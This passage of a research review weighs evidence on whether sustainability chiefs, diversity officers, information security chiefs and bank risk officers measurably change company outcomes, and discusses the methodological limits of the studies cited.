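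| Fu and colleagues | 442 companies, 2005–2014 | Rated conduct with and without a chief | More responsible activity and a larger fall in irresponsible activity |

Companies with sustainability chiefs may get favorable ratings because rating agencies give them credit for having the post. Robert Strand found in 2013 that companies with a sustainability chief in the top management team were more likely to be in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies chosen for their sustainability. Peters and colleagues infer that the people who run the index treat the post as a sign of good management. If so, a company can raise its score by announcing the appointment, before the new chief has done anything.

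A more recent study fits this suspicion. Jasa, Le and Nie (2025), in *Chief Sustainability Officer's Impact on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance Measures*, report that companies with a sustainability chief have higher ratings for their environmental record, treatment of people and governance. The result held when they compared companies with similar traits. But they also found that total ratings rose in the first year of the appointment.

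A chief who starts in March could publish a better report by December, but she could not easily replace a furnace or redesign a production line in that time. The early rise may therefore come from the post itself or from better disclosure, though it could also reflect projects the company began before appointing her.

Other research suggests that companies with good environmental ratings can still be willing to pollute for profit. Accounting researchers have found that American companies release more toxic chemicals in years when they only just meet earnings forecasts, and that the extra releases are larger at companies with higher environmental ratings. Highly rated companies still polluted less on average, so the ratings are informative, but they don't seem to reflect what managers do under pressure.

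Credit that raters give for the post itself can't explain all the findings. Peters and colleagues also used ratings and found no average effect, perhaps because they counted concerns, and a new title doesn't lower that count. It is harder to explain why their result differs from that of Fu and colleagues, whose largest effect was on irresponsible conduct, which is close to what a count of concerns measures.

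The two studies covered different years. Peters and colleagues examined some of the first appointments, most of which came at the end of the study period, so there was little time to see results. Fu and colleagues had data until 2014, and they studied whether a company had a chief rather than what happened after it appointed one. If well-run companies keep their sustainability chiefs and badly run ones drop the post after a few years, the companies that still have a chief will look better even if chiefs achieve nothing.

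The choice of controls can also affect the results. Peters and colleagues adjusted for changes in the age of a company's plants and equipment after the appointment. This makes sense if old equipment pollutes more for reasons unrelated to the chief. But if her main achievement was to get an old furnace replaced, the adjustment would hide part of her effect. They found little sign that equipment age mattered much, so the adjustment probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement.

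Ratings also can't explain why the two studies of toxic releases conflict, since both used the same inventory. Kanashiro and Rivera's six years of data ended in 2011, when few chiefs had been in office for long. The factory study continued until 2020, after many more companies had created the post, and it compared plants before and after a chief was appointed. Early chiefs may have joined companies in trouble over pollution, while later ones joined companies whose investors wanted steady reductions. The factory study's result may also reflect a general cleanup at companies that were modernizing anyway.

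To compare these explanations, a study would need to track the same plants with both methods and report results for early and late appointments separately. If the 20% reduction disappeared when the data stopped in 2011, the period would explain the conflict. If it remained, the comparison of plants instead of companies would be a better explanation.

### Carbon is a different test

A sustainability chief who cuts toxic releases may not cut greenhouse gases. A factory can often reduce a toxic release by changing one chemical or adding a treatment unit. Most carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, so cutting it may require the factory to change its energy source or produce less. Some factories destroy solvent vapors by burning them with natural gas, which reduces toxic releases but adds carbon dioxide.

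Recent research on pay suggests that formal commitments by top management often do little to reduce carbon emissions. *Rewarding Green Goals* (Loaiza and Probst, 2026) studied companies worldwide from 2015 to 2024 that began to link the chief executive's bonus to environmental performance. The estimated effects on greenhouse gas emissions were small and not statistically significant. The environmental part of the bonus was usually small compared with total pay, and it mostly depended on unverifiable criteria rather than emissions targets.

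This suggests what to look for in studies of sustainability chiefs, though it is not evidence about them. A chief executive with a small bonus for "showing leadership on climate" has little reason to close a profitable coal-fired plant. A sustainability chief has less power, so she is unlikely to get the plant closed unless someone with authority over it has a reason to agree. Besides recording whether a company has a sustainability chief, researchers who study carbon could record whether it sets targets in tonnes and whether plant managers lose pay for missing them.

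### Profit and share price

Researchers have studied whether sustainability chiefs benefit shareholders. Frank Wiengarten and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an appointment can be followed by better financial performance, and Chen reports that companies had a higher Tobin's q a year after appointing a chief. *When do appointments of corporate sustainability executives affect shareholder value?* is an event study of how share prices react to news of an appointment. These results can't show whether a company pollutes less. Investors may welcome a chief because they expect her to cut waste, or because they expect her to protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity while its factories pollute as much as before.

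## Diversity officers: workforce records before and after the appointment

Researchers have better data on outcomes for diversity officers than for most other specialist officers. American companies with more than 100 employees must report to the government every year how many women and members of each racial group they employ in nine broad types of job. As with toxic releases, appointing an officer does not in itself change the figures.

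The results conflict even when the data are good. Private employers had more women and Black people in management jobs after they put someone in charge of diversity, but universities hardly changed whom they hired after appointing a chief diversity officer.

### Private workplaces, 1971 to 2002

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly examined whether seven common diversity measures changed who became a manager. They drew a random sample of workplaces from the federal reports, at most one per company, and asked a personnel manager at 833 of them when each measure had started and stopped. The response rate was 67%. After dropping incomplete cases, they had 708 workplaces, with a median of 25 years of reports for each.

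The model used fixed effects for each workplace and year, and workforce data from one year after the measures were in place. It also controlled for changes in size, lawsuits, the local labor force and many other factors. The results are changes in odds, where the odds are the share of managers who belong to a group divided by the share who do not. In workplaces that hired full-time diversity staff, white women held 15.7% of management jobs beforehand, so the odds were 0.186. An 11% rise takes the odds to 0.207, or 17.1% of the jobs.

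| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programs | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
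| Mentoring programs | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The top three measures make someone responsible for results. An affirmative action plan does this because federal rules required contractors to write one every year, with hiring goals, and to name a staff member with the authority and resources to carry it out. Only full-time staff and committees were followed by gains for all three groups. Training did little or nothing, but 39% of the workplaces had it by 2002, while only 11% had full-time diversity staff.

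The gains were small in absolute terms. The average workplace had about 700 employees, roughly 87 of them managers. Hiring diversity staff would add between one and two managers from the three groups combined, most of them white women. The federal category of "management" covers every job above first-line supervisor, so the data cannot show whether anyone became an executive.

A new chief executive who cared about diversity might both hire an officer and promote more women, and fixed effects would not remove the resulting bias. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of such events two and three years before each measure began, and controlling for them hardly changed the results. The results also held when they compared only workplaces that eventually adopted a given measure. These checks make it less likely that adopters were simply changing faster than other firms, but neither rules out a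 change of leadership in the same year as the appointment.

The model may understate what officers achieve because it controls for special efforts to recruit women and minorities, which came before gains for all three groups. Earlier research by Edelman and Stephen Petterson had found that equal-opportunity offices increased diversity only by expanding such recruitment. If a new officer starts a recruitment drive, the model's estimate of the officer's effect leaves out any gains from that drive.

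### Other measures work better when someone is responsible

Kalev and colleagues also tested whether training, ratings, networking and mentoring worked better in workplaces that had diversity staff, a committee or an affirmative action plan. Each of the four clearly worked better for only one of the three groups. Mentoring raised Black women's odds by about 35% in workplaces with one of these structures, but had no clear effect on them elsewhere. Networking worked better for Black men only in the sense that their odds fell less after it was introduced, by about 5% with such a structure compared with 16% without one.

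Of the 12 combinations of program and disadvantaged group, four showed clear improvement. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the pattern is probably real, but it is less consistent than the general claim implies.

The researchers explain this with an idea from the sociologist Max Weber, that executives who want a specialized goal met should appoint a specialist to pursue it. A line manager with a production quota will neglect diversity if everyone shares responsibility for it and no specific person is in charge. Meyer and Rowan had described delegating a matter to professionals as one way organizations keep policy separate from practice, but here the gap between the two seems wider where there is no professional to follow up.

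However, this test combined the three ways of assigning responsibility, and by 2002 affirmative action plans were almost six times as common as full-time staff. The person responsible was therefore often someone who wrote an annual plan alongside other duties. The result is better evidence for giving a named person the task than for creating a senior post.

Full-time staff also made more difference to Black managers at companies without government contracts. The odds rose by 23% for Black women and 27% for Black men at these companies, compared with 8% and 10% at contractors. This seems to contradict the finding that sustainability chiefs did better under strict regulation. A full-time officer probably added less at contractors because they already had to make someone responsible.

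### Chief diversity officers at universities

Since the early 2000s, American universities have been appointing chief diversity officers, who usually rank with the vice presidents. Advocates of the role want the officer to report to the president. Bradley, Garven and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring*, worked out when each of 462 universities first appointed one. They hired a company to search websites, press releases, organizational charts and LinkedIn, and then a coauthor and a research assistant each repeated the search. Among universities that were not historically Black institutions, the share with such an officer rose from 5% in 2001 to 68% in 2016.

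The economists measured the share of new hires who were Black, Hispanic or Native American, a category that included Pacific Islanders. Universities had to report this to the Department of Education every other year. Unlike Kalev and colleagues, the economists did not count white women, who had gained the most management jobs in private workplaces.

In 2016, the share of minority faculty was 3.3 percentage points lower at universities with a diversity officer than at those without, compared with a gap of 0.4 points in 2001. Universities kept moving from one group to the other, so the gap partly reflects which ones created the post and does not by itself show that the officers did harm. The main model instead used fixed effects for each university and year, and looked at hires made while an officer was in place.

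The table gives the estimates for all the universities, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Each interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Type of hire | Average minority share | Estimated effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty not on the tenure track | 11.3% | +0.8 | −0.6 to +2.2 |
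| Tenure-track faculty | 10.7% | −0.6 | −1.8 to +0.6 |
| Faculty hired with tenure | 10.6% | −2.4 | −5.3 to +0.6 |
| Administrators | 16.8% | +1.2 | −1.3 to +3.8 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals rule out more in some rows than in others. If a chief diversity officer raised the odds for minority candidates by 14%, as diversity staff did for Black men in private workplaces, the minority share of tenure-track hires would rise by about 1.3 percentage points. The data exclude an effect that large for tenure-track and tenured faculty. At a university that hires 50 tenure-track professors a year, the largest increase in the interval would add one minority professor about every three years. For administrators, a 14% rise in the odds would raise the minority share of hires by 1.9 points, which is well inside the interval. The working paper is therefore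 weak evidence that chief diversity officers make no difference to administrative hiring.

Bradley and colleagues tried to account for selection with an instrument, the share of other leading research universities that already had an officer. With this method, the minority share of faculty hired with tenure was 5 to 6 percentage points lower when an officer was in place, a statistically significant difference.

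That result deserves little weight because the instrument appears to be flawed. If universities copy their peers, those with more officers among their peers should be more likely to have one, but the estimated relationship was strongly negative. This is probably because each research university is left out of its own peer group, so in any given year universities with an officer have one fewer among their peers than universities without one. Once the model removes changes common to all universities, the instrument mostly reflects whether the university itself had an officer, which is the choice it was supposed to replace.

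In the published version, *The impact of chief diversity officers on diverse faculty hiring* (2022), Bradley, Garven and colleagues extended the data to 2019. They report that the confidence intervals around the immediate effect "tightly contain zero" and that effects remained small and insignificant within four years of the appointment. They also cite newer methods for handling appointments made in different years. These methods matter more for universities than for the private workplaces, because two-thirds of the universities had appointed an officer by 2016, leaving fewer without one for comparison.

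Baker and Koedel (2024) recount that universities invested heavily in diversity after racial protests on campuses in 2015 and 2016. Yale began a $50 million program to diversify its faculty, and the University of Michigan pledged $85 million for a broader plan. If universities that appointed officers also tended to spend more, the estimates should have been too favorable to the officers, which makes the lack of an effect more striking. But if universities without officers spent just as much, the spending could have hidden a difference that the officers made.

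### Why the results differ

A chief diversity officer at a university has little say over who becomes a professor, because academic departments choose their own colleagues and a vice president cannot easily overrule them on their own subject. By contrast, a full-time diversity manager at a workplace with 700 employees can know most of the people who decide promotions, and those people usually answer to the same boss.

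Departments also choose from a limited pool. In 2016, minority candidates earned 14.1% of the doctorates awarded to American citizens and permanent residents, but only 6.4% in physics and astronomy. A private employer can promote women and minorities who already work there, but a university can't fill faculty posts by promoting its office staff. A national shortage does not fully explain the result, though, because universities with officers could still have attracted more of the available candidates than their rivals. Bradley and colleagues tested for this by comparing each university's hiring with the overall rate that year, and again found no effect.

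The comparison groups also differed. Most universities had equal-opportunity offices long before they appointed a chief diversity officer, so the study measures what an executive adds to an existing office. Kalev and colleagues often measured the change when employers with no full-time diversity staff appointed someone. Their results for government contractors, which already had someone responsible, are more comparable to the university results. An 8% to 10% rise in the odds would add 0.8 or 0.9 points to the minority share of tenure-track hires, much closer to the 0.6-point maximum consistent with the university data.

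Slow faculty turnover is a less convincing explanation, because the university study counted only new hires. Tenured professors can stay for decades, so even a large change in hiring would take years to alter the whole faculty, but the makeup of new hires could change within a year or two. Bradley and colleagues' data did not allow them to measure departures, so an officer who persuaded minority professors to stay would have appeared to have no effect. The counts of managers in private workplaces, by contrast, include people the employer kept.

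Some universities may also have created the post to calm critics. Appointments tended to follow slow growth in student applications, and the economists mention bad publicity as one possible cause. They could not distinguish universities that wanted to change their hiring from those that wanted to placate critics.

Limited authority and the existing offices probably explain much of the difference. Selection may explain some of the rest, since the private employers that hired full-time diversity staff were a small minority and may have been unusually determined to change.

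### Later evidence from firms

More recent work supports the finding on private workplaces. Christopher Newport University's *Management Diversity is an Often Unmet Goal* (2024) describes research that used three decades of data from more than 800 American firms and found that paid diversity roles, formal mentoring and targeted recruitment were among the most effective practices. But Dobbin and Kalev compiled the data, so the two results are not independent, and any flaw in how they collected it could affect both.

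Companies that suffered a public controversy over diversity hired more diverse staff afterwards, but so many left that workforce diversity rose by only 0.4 percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A diversity officer judged on hiring alone could therefore look successful even if the workforce had barely changed.

Officers might reduce departures more through ordinary benefits than through diversity programs. Times Higher Education reports that parental leave and help with childcare are very effective at keeping Black, Hispanic and Asian American staff. Kalev and colleagues likewise found more women in management after employers adopted family policies, but they counted these policies separately from the diversity staff who may have pushed for them.

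### Removing the post as a test

Until recently, researchers could study the appointment of diversity officers but rarely their removal. Only one university in the 2018 working paper had abolished the post, and private employers had rarely dropped any of the seven measures. That changed with the political backlash, as a Texas law required public universities to close their diversity offices from January 2024. In 2025, Meta disbanded its diversity team and the University of Michigan announced it would close its central diversity office.

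If diversity officers matter as much as the private-sector estimates suggest, the share of women and Black people in management should gradually fall at companies that cut the post, compared with similar companies that keep it. The university estimates suggest that cutting the post would have little effect on faculty hiring. A company that chooses to cut the post may already have lost interest in diversity, so cuts required by state law would be a better test.

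Even when a diversity office is forced to close, other changes usually happen at the same time. The Texas law also stopped public universities from asking job applicants for diversity statements, and the law itself may have led some candidates to avoid the state. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required private federal contractors to have affirmative action plans. A later fall in minority managers at a contractor could therefore come from losing the officer, the plan or the threat of a federal review. Kalev and colleagues had found that such reviews increased the odds of being a manager by about 8% each for white women and Black men.

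*Is DEI Valuable to Investors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that when Florida announced a law restricting workplace diversity programs in 2022, shares of Florida companies fell by 1.8 percentage points more than those of similar companies elsewhere. Share prices cannot settle whether diversity officers change a company's workforce, because investors may have expected a worse workforce or only lawsuits and bad publicity.

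A stable workforce after an officer's removal would also be ambiguous. The officer may have had no effect, or may have spent ten years getting managers to advertise every vacancy, which they then kept doing. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the company kept the procedures and whether anyone still checked that managers followed them.

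## Security chiefs: reporting lines and breach records

The chief information security officer often reports to the chief information officer, who runs the company's computer systems. Many security specialists object that this puts the person who looks for weaknesses in the systems under the person who runs them. They would rather have the security chief report to the chief executive, and some claim that companies with this arrangement have fewer or less costly breaches (incidents that expose data or let intruders into a system).

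That claim rests mostly on surveys by consultants, magazines and security vendors. Peer-reviewed studies have linked breaches to the expertise of chief executives, finance chiefs and boards, but few have examined the security chief. Only one appears to have tested the reporting line, and it did not show that any arrangement leads to fewer breaches.

### Standing or closeness to the systems

Suppose a retailer wants to launch a payment app before Christmas. The security chief finds that the app stores card numbers unencrypted, and a fix would take six weeks. The information chief's bonus depends on launching on time and within budget. If the security chief reports to him, he can overrule her, and the chief executive may never hear about the card numbers. If she reports to the chief executive, she can make her case to someone who would also have to answer for a breach.

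According to TechTarget's *Ideal CISO reporting structure is to high-level business leaders*, companies that put security under the information chief often add it to their own software late in a project. The article also describes drawbacks of having the security chief report to other executives. A finance chief may pay only for what auditors require, and a risk chief is a suitable boss only at a company that already manages risk well.

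The two jobs can also differ in scope. An information chief may run only internal systems such as email and payroll, while the security chief also has to protect the products the company sells. Ellis, a security specialist, told Fortune (2024) that making one chief report to the other creates "unhealthy tension".

The case for having the security chief report to the information chief is that security depends on the information chief's staff, who install software updates, set up accounts and decide which machines can connect to each other. A security chief outside that department may know less about the systems and have more trouble getting anyone to fix them.

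The credit bureau Equifax separated the two jobs, with bad results. According to an account in Krebs on Security (2018), its security chief and information chief once clashed so badly that the company moved security into the legal department. Their successors kept the arrangement, and the two departments rarely communicated. In 2017 hackers stole data on more than 140 million people through a known software flaw. The security staff had told colleagues to fix the flaw, but nobody fixed the affected system in time.

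Equifax later had its security chief report to the chief executive, so both sides can cite the case. The separation may have caused the poor coordination, or reporting to the legal department may have left the security chief with too little standing to insist on the fix.

A chief executive may also be unable to judge what a security chief says. *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), an interpretive study of the role, compares the security chief to a soothsayer for senior managers, who find the subject mysterious and frightening. It suggests that the chief's insecure position encourages self-serving behavior, or "cyber sophistry". An information chief would more easily notice if a security chief exaggerated a threat to get a bigger budget, but might also have reasons to dismiss a real threat.

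IANS Research's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) found no standard hierarchy for security chiefs and said the choice depends on industry, government regulation and public scrutiny.

Estimates of how many security chiefs work under an information chief vary widely. Fortune reports that the investment firm YL Ventures interviewed 50 security executives and put the share at a quarter. *No. 12* of the newsletter Material Incidents used companies' annual reports and put it at nearly 40%. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, cites an American survey in which 72% reported to the head of information technology (IT), who is often but not always the chief information officer. These samples differ too much to show a trend.

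### Surveys behind the common claims

After a massive data breach in autumn 2013, the retailer Target hired a new security chief in 2014 and had him report to the chief information officer. Some security experts criticized this reporting line, but another expert, John Pescatore, replied that there was "zero real-world correlation" between it and a company's security.

The CSO magazine column *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) disputed this with a survey of more than 9,000 people. Companies whose security chief reported to the information chief had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than companies whose security chief reported to the chief executive. The previous year's survey showed the same basic pattern.

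The sample is large but not random. According to PwC's *Defending yesterday*, the consulting firm and the magazines CIO and CSO emailed invitations to the magazines' readers and PwC's clients. PwC gives a margin of error of less than 1%, but this accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for differences between people who chose to reply and everyone else.

The column also does not adjust for company size. At a small company, the security chief may report to the chief executive simply because there are few managers in between, and a small company usually has less to lose from a breach.

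Average losses can also depend on a few very large losses. The average loss in PwC's next survey was $2.7 million, Global Security Mag (2014) reported. In a group of 1,000 companies with that average, an extra loss of $124 million at each of ten companies would raise the average by 46%. Respondents also reported only the incidents they knew about, and PwC's head of cybersecurity said the true scale of breaches was much higher.

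Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* makes a similar claim based on the firm's own survey. Among security decision-makers at companies where the security chief reported to the chief executive or the board, 19% estimated that their company had experienced three to five breaches, compared with 29% where the chief reported to an IT executive. These figures leave out companies with fewer than three or more than five breaches, so they do not show which group had more breaches overall.

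Forrester's budget figures fit the argument about standing more directly. Of the security leaders under a chief executive or board, 25% said someone above them challenged their budgets, compared with 34% of those under IT. But the difference is modest, and companies that take security seriously may both promote the security chief and approve the budget.

Other surveys examine the cost of a breach and whether a company has a security chief. *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* (Prince, 2010) describes Ponemon Institute research in five countries, which found that breaches cost an average of 21% less per exposed record where a security chief led the response. *Cos Employing CISOs Report Reduced Data Breach Costs* (Firstpost, 2017) describes a later American study by Ponemon and Symantec, a seller of security software. That study put the saving at 35% for companies whose security chief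 was responsible for protecting data across the whole business.

Cost per record can make large companies look better than they are. Suppose every breach costs $1 million plus $50 for each exposed record. A breach of 10,000 records then costs $150 per record, while one of 50,000 costs $70 per record. If large companies are more likely to have a security chief and also lose more records per breach, security chiefs will seem to lower the cost per record even if they have no effect.

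TechTarget also cites research by the advisory firm Nemertes, which it says used objective measures of success, but gives no figures.

### What the academic studies measured

In *The role of the chief information security officer*, Karanja (2017) noted that there was little academic research on security chiefs. In 2025, *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* still called the field nascent.

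Gao found only one earlier study that tested the security chief's reporting line. In *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions*, Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018) found that internal auditors and security staff got on better when the security chief reported independently of IT. Organizations where they got on better reported more control weaknesses and detected more security incidents, both before and after they caused material harm.

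Steinbart and colleagues treat more detection as a sign of effective security. This is reasonable, since a company cannot fix a problem it hasn't found, but more detection doesn't show whether the number of incidents fell. Gao's summary reverses one of the results. It links an independent reporting line to fewer control weaknesses, but the study's abstract reports more.

Gao also tested the reporting line, but measured profit rather than breaches. The sample was S&P 1500 companies outside the IT industry from 2016 to 2020. Where the security chief reported to the head of IT, companies that talked more about security on calls with investors had lower operating income in the next quarter. This pattern did not appear where the chief reported to someone else. However, that arrangement accounted for only 1.8% of the 12,979 quarterly observations, and a company could save money on security now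 but have more breaches later.

Studies that count breaches look at other executives. Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang, in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, used data from 2003 to 2008 and found fewer breaches at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. A poster on the same research, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status*, lists 232 breaches at public companies, taken from news services and technology websites. The poster reports a coefficient of −0.366, which would mean about 31% lower odds of a breach in a standard logistic model. But it is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the evidence is modest.

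*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* covers breaches from 2005 to 2017. Companies reported fewer breaches if their chief executive or finance chief had IT expertise, or if a chief information officer belonged to the top management team. The results held when the researchers compared companies with similar traits.

This complicates the case against having the security chief report to the information chief. If a senior information chief helps prevent breaches, that reporting line may work well. But ISTARI's *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* summarizes another paper in which companies that publicly disclosed having an information chief were more likely to suffer a breach. Companies with more valuable data attract more hackers, and they may also be more likely to appoint an information chief and tell investors about it.

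In *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, Li, Krause and Withers (2026) studied whether chief executives of Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018 had worked in IT and whether directors also sat on the boards of technology companies. Both were associated with a lower likelihood of a breach at the larger companies, compared with the smaller ones, and each strengthened the effect of the other. Li and colleagues suggest that a large company has more resources for security but also more bureaucracy to overcome.

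One study of security chiefs in the top management team, *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, measured innovation and found more of it at S&P 1500 companies that had such a chief. An earlier version in Gao's dissertation covers 1,592 companies from 2008 to 2020 and estimates that those with a security chief on the team filed about 8% more successful patent applications. This is some evidence against the fear that a powerful security chief will delay new products.

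The security chief may not have caused the 8% difference in patents. Gao used two instruments for the appointment: how many companies in the same industry had a security chief in the top team, and how many breaches those companies had suffered. The coefficient then rose from 0.08 to 4.84. Taken literally, the new coefficient means that appointing a security chief multiplies a company's patents by more than 100. The instruments were probably picking up something else, such as an industry-wide move into digital products.

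| Study | Whose role or expertise | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinbart and colleagues | Security chief's reporting line | Relationship with internal audit | Better if independent of IT |
| Gao | Security chief's reporting line | Operating income | No drop with more talk of security if the chief is outside IT |
| *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* | Security chief in the top team | Innovation | Higher |
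| Kwon and colleagues | IT executive in the top team | Breaches | Fewer |
| *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* | Chief executive, finance chief and information chief | Reported breaches | Fewer |
| Li and colleagues | Chief executive and board | Likelihood of a breach | Lower at larger companies |

The first three studies in the table are about security chiefs, and the last three are about breaches and don't look at the chiefs. None of the six tests whether security chiefs reduce breaches.

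### When better security means more recorded breaches

Even a study that linked security chiefs to breaches would have to account for undetected breaches. In an invented example, hackers break into a company 90 times a year, mostly in small ways, and the company detects a third of the break-ins. The table shows what its records might look like a year after it hires a security chief.

| | True breaches | Share detected | Recorded breaches |
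|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hire | 90 | One third | 30 |
| After hiring a good chief | 60 | Two thirds | 40 |
| After hiring a bad chief | 90 | One sixth | 15 |

A good security chief who doubles the share of breaches detected and cuts the true number by a third will see recorded breaches rise by a third, while recorded breaches will fall by half under a bad chief who prevents nothing and lets monitoring lapse until the share detected halves. When the share detected doubles, recorded breaches fall only if true breaches fall by more than half.

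Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the numbers. Steinbart and colleagues would count the rise from 30 to 40 as a success, but researchers who use recorded breaches to measure poor security would count it as a failure.

Public records are a further complication because they include a breach only after the company discloses it or a journalist finds out about it. In a separate study of public companies that had suffered breaches, Gao found that companies notified the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, sooner if their technology executives were highly paid and later if their other executives were. Executives therefore seem to affect when a breach becomes public as well as whether it happens. The legal cases against the security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds may also have made other security chiefs more eager to disclose.

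One remedy is to count breaches that outsiders discover, as when a bank traces a wave of card fraud back to a retailer. If outsiders find a tenth of all breaches regardless of what the company does, their count would fall from 9 to 6 under the good chief and stay at 9 under the bad one. Numbers that small vary by chance, so researchers would need data from many companies. A company could also hire testers to attempt the same break-ins before and after it appoints a chief.

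### Chiefs who arrive after a breach

Target and Equifax both changed the security chief's job after a breach, and Citicorp created the post after one. As with other officers, the new chief may look ineffective because old weaknesses remain, or effective because an unusually bad year has passed.

Forrester's survey doesn't rule out breaches as the reason companies moved the security chief under the chief executive. Forrester thinks it does, since these companies had fewer recent breaches, but the survey covered only about the last 12 months. A company that suffered a serious breach two years ago might have responded by promoting its security chief this way and spending heavily on new systems, and then had few breaches in the year the survey covered.

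A breach at a competitor can also prompt an appointment. In Gao's data, a company was more likely to have a security chief in the top team if others in its industry had recently suffered breaches. One more breach per ten of those companies was associated with an increase of about 3.4 percentage points, which is large given that only 8% of the observations had such a chief. Companies that hire after a rival's breach have not necessarily had a bad year for breaches themselves, so they may give a fairer test of what the chief achieves. The test is still imperfect, because hackers who succeed at one bank or retailer may try the same method on the next.

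Better data on reporting lines now exist. SEC rules that took effect in late 2023 required public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage security risks, and to disclose serious incidents soon after judging them material. Material Incidents counted reporting lines from these annual reports. Researchers could also use the reports to find companies that changed whom their security chief reports to, and check whether a breach at the company or a competitor came first.

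## Bank risk officers: a legal mandate as a natural experiment

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators made large banks appoint a chief risk officer. A bank that appoints one only because it has to may not have already decided to be more cautious. The rule therefore gave researchers a natural experiment, an event outside firms' control that sorts them into groups for comparison.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, found no sign that the rule made banks safer. But only four banks in their comparison had to appoint an officer, so this is weak evidence that risk chiefs achieve nothing. In studies of banks that made their own choices about risk chiefs, banks with powerful ones had smaller losses on their worst days, but banks with a risk chief held more of the riskiest financial contracts.

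### What the rules required

A chief risk officer's staff add up the possible losses from every part of the bank and compare the total with limits the board has approved. For example, one department may lend to homeowners while another holds securities backed by similar mortgages. Each position may look small on its own, but a fall in house prices would cause losses on both.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, required every publicly traded bank with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate risk committee on its board. The committee needed an independent chair and at least one expert in risk management, and had to meet at least once a quarter. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion.

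Banks with at least $50 billion in assets also had to have a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve, which supervises these banks, added this requirement in rules that it proposed in December 2011 and completed in March 2014, with a deadline of January 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that the Act itself does not spell out the requirement. The officer had to have experience evaluating a bank's risks and report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee.

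### Which banks had to change

Balasubramanyan and colleagues collected data from 2005 to 2015 on 94 publicly traded banks that had at least $3 billion in assets in at least one of those years. They counted a bank as having a risk chief if an executive's title contained the word "risk", so a chief credit officer did not count. They could not tell from the banks' filings whether a risk chief had the required expertise or reporting line, so they tested only whether a bank had one.

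Their main measure of risk was share price volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily returns over a year. The median was 0.017, so on most days the return was within about 1.7 percentage points of its average. They also measured tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of days, because a risk chief's main task is to prevent very large losses.

The treated banks were those that were above the size threshold in both 2010 and 2014 and did not yet have what the law required when the Act passed. The comparison group consisted of the many equally large banks that already did. Both groups had to follow the rest of the Act, including its new stress tests and trading restrictions. If those rules affected both groups equally, their effects cancel out in the comparison.

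This gave 14 treated and 38 comparison banks for the risk committee, and 4 treated and 19 comparison banks for the officer.

The researchers then estimated a difference-in-differences equation:

Risk = β0 + β1 × Treated + β2 × After + β3 × (Treated × After) + controls + bank fixed effects + error

"Treated" equals 1 for a bank that had to appoint a risk officer and 0 for a comparison bank that already had one. "After" equals 1 for years after 2010. Banks had almost five years to comply, so the researchers left out any years between the passage of the Act and a treated bank's compliance. β2 is the change in risk at comparison banks, and β3 is the change at treated banks minus the change at comparison banks. If the rule worked as intended, β3 should be negative.

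The equation includes a separate baseline for each bank, but a model with those baselines could not estimate β1, because a bank's treated status never changes. The published table reports a value for β1, so its results probably come from a model without the baselines.

### Four banks and a financial crisis

Share prices became less volatile in both groups after 2010. Average volatility fell from 0.032 to 0.017 at banks that already had a risk chief, and from 0.025 to 0.013 at the four banks that had to appoint one. The fall was 0.003 larger in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

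With controls for profits, borrowing, loans and other traits, the estimated effect of the officer became +0.004 and statistically significant, which is 23% of the median and in the wrong direction. The table gives the officer estimates for each measure, with and without the two worst years of the crisis.

| Measure | All years | Without 2008 and 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of daily returns | +0.004 (significant) | −0.001 (not significant) |
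| Tail risk | +0.010 (significant) | Not reported |
| Chance of default within a year, in percentage points | +0.111 (not significant) | −0.050 (not significant) |
| Derivatives held for trading, relative to assets | +1.427 (not significant) | +1.916 (not significant) |

The apparent increase in volatility at the four treated banks depends on the crisis. The two groups had similar volatility before it, but in 2008 and 2009 volatility rose more at the comparison banks, which already had officers. Their volatility then had further to fall once markets recovered, which makes the treated banks look worse by comparison. The chemical spill in the earlier invented example caused the same problem, except that here the comparison group had the bad years.

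Even excluding the crisis, the result is not good evidence of no effect. The published figures are rounded, but they imply a standard error of about 0.002, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 0.005, more than a quarter of the median, to an increase of about 0.003. With only four treated banks, even that range is probably too narrow, because standard significance tests tend to overstate certainty when one group is so small. A merger or a bad portfolio of loans at a single bank could change the average.

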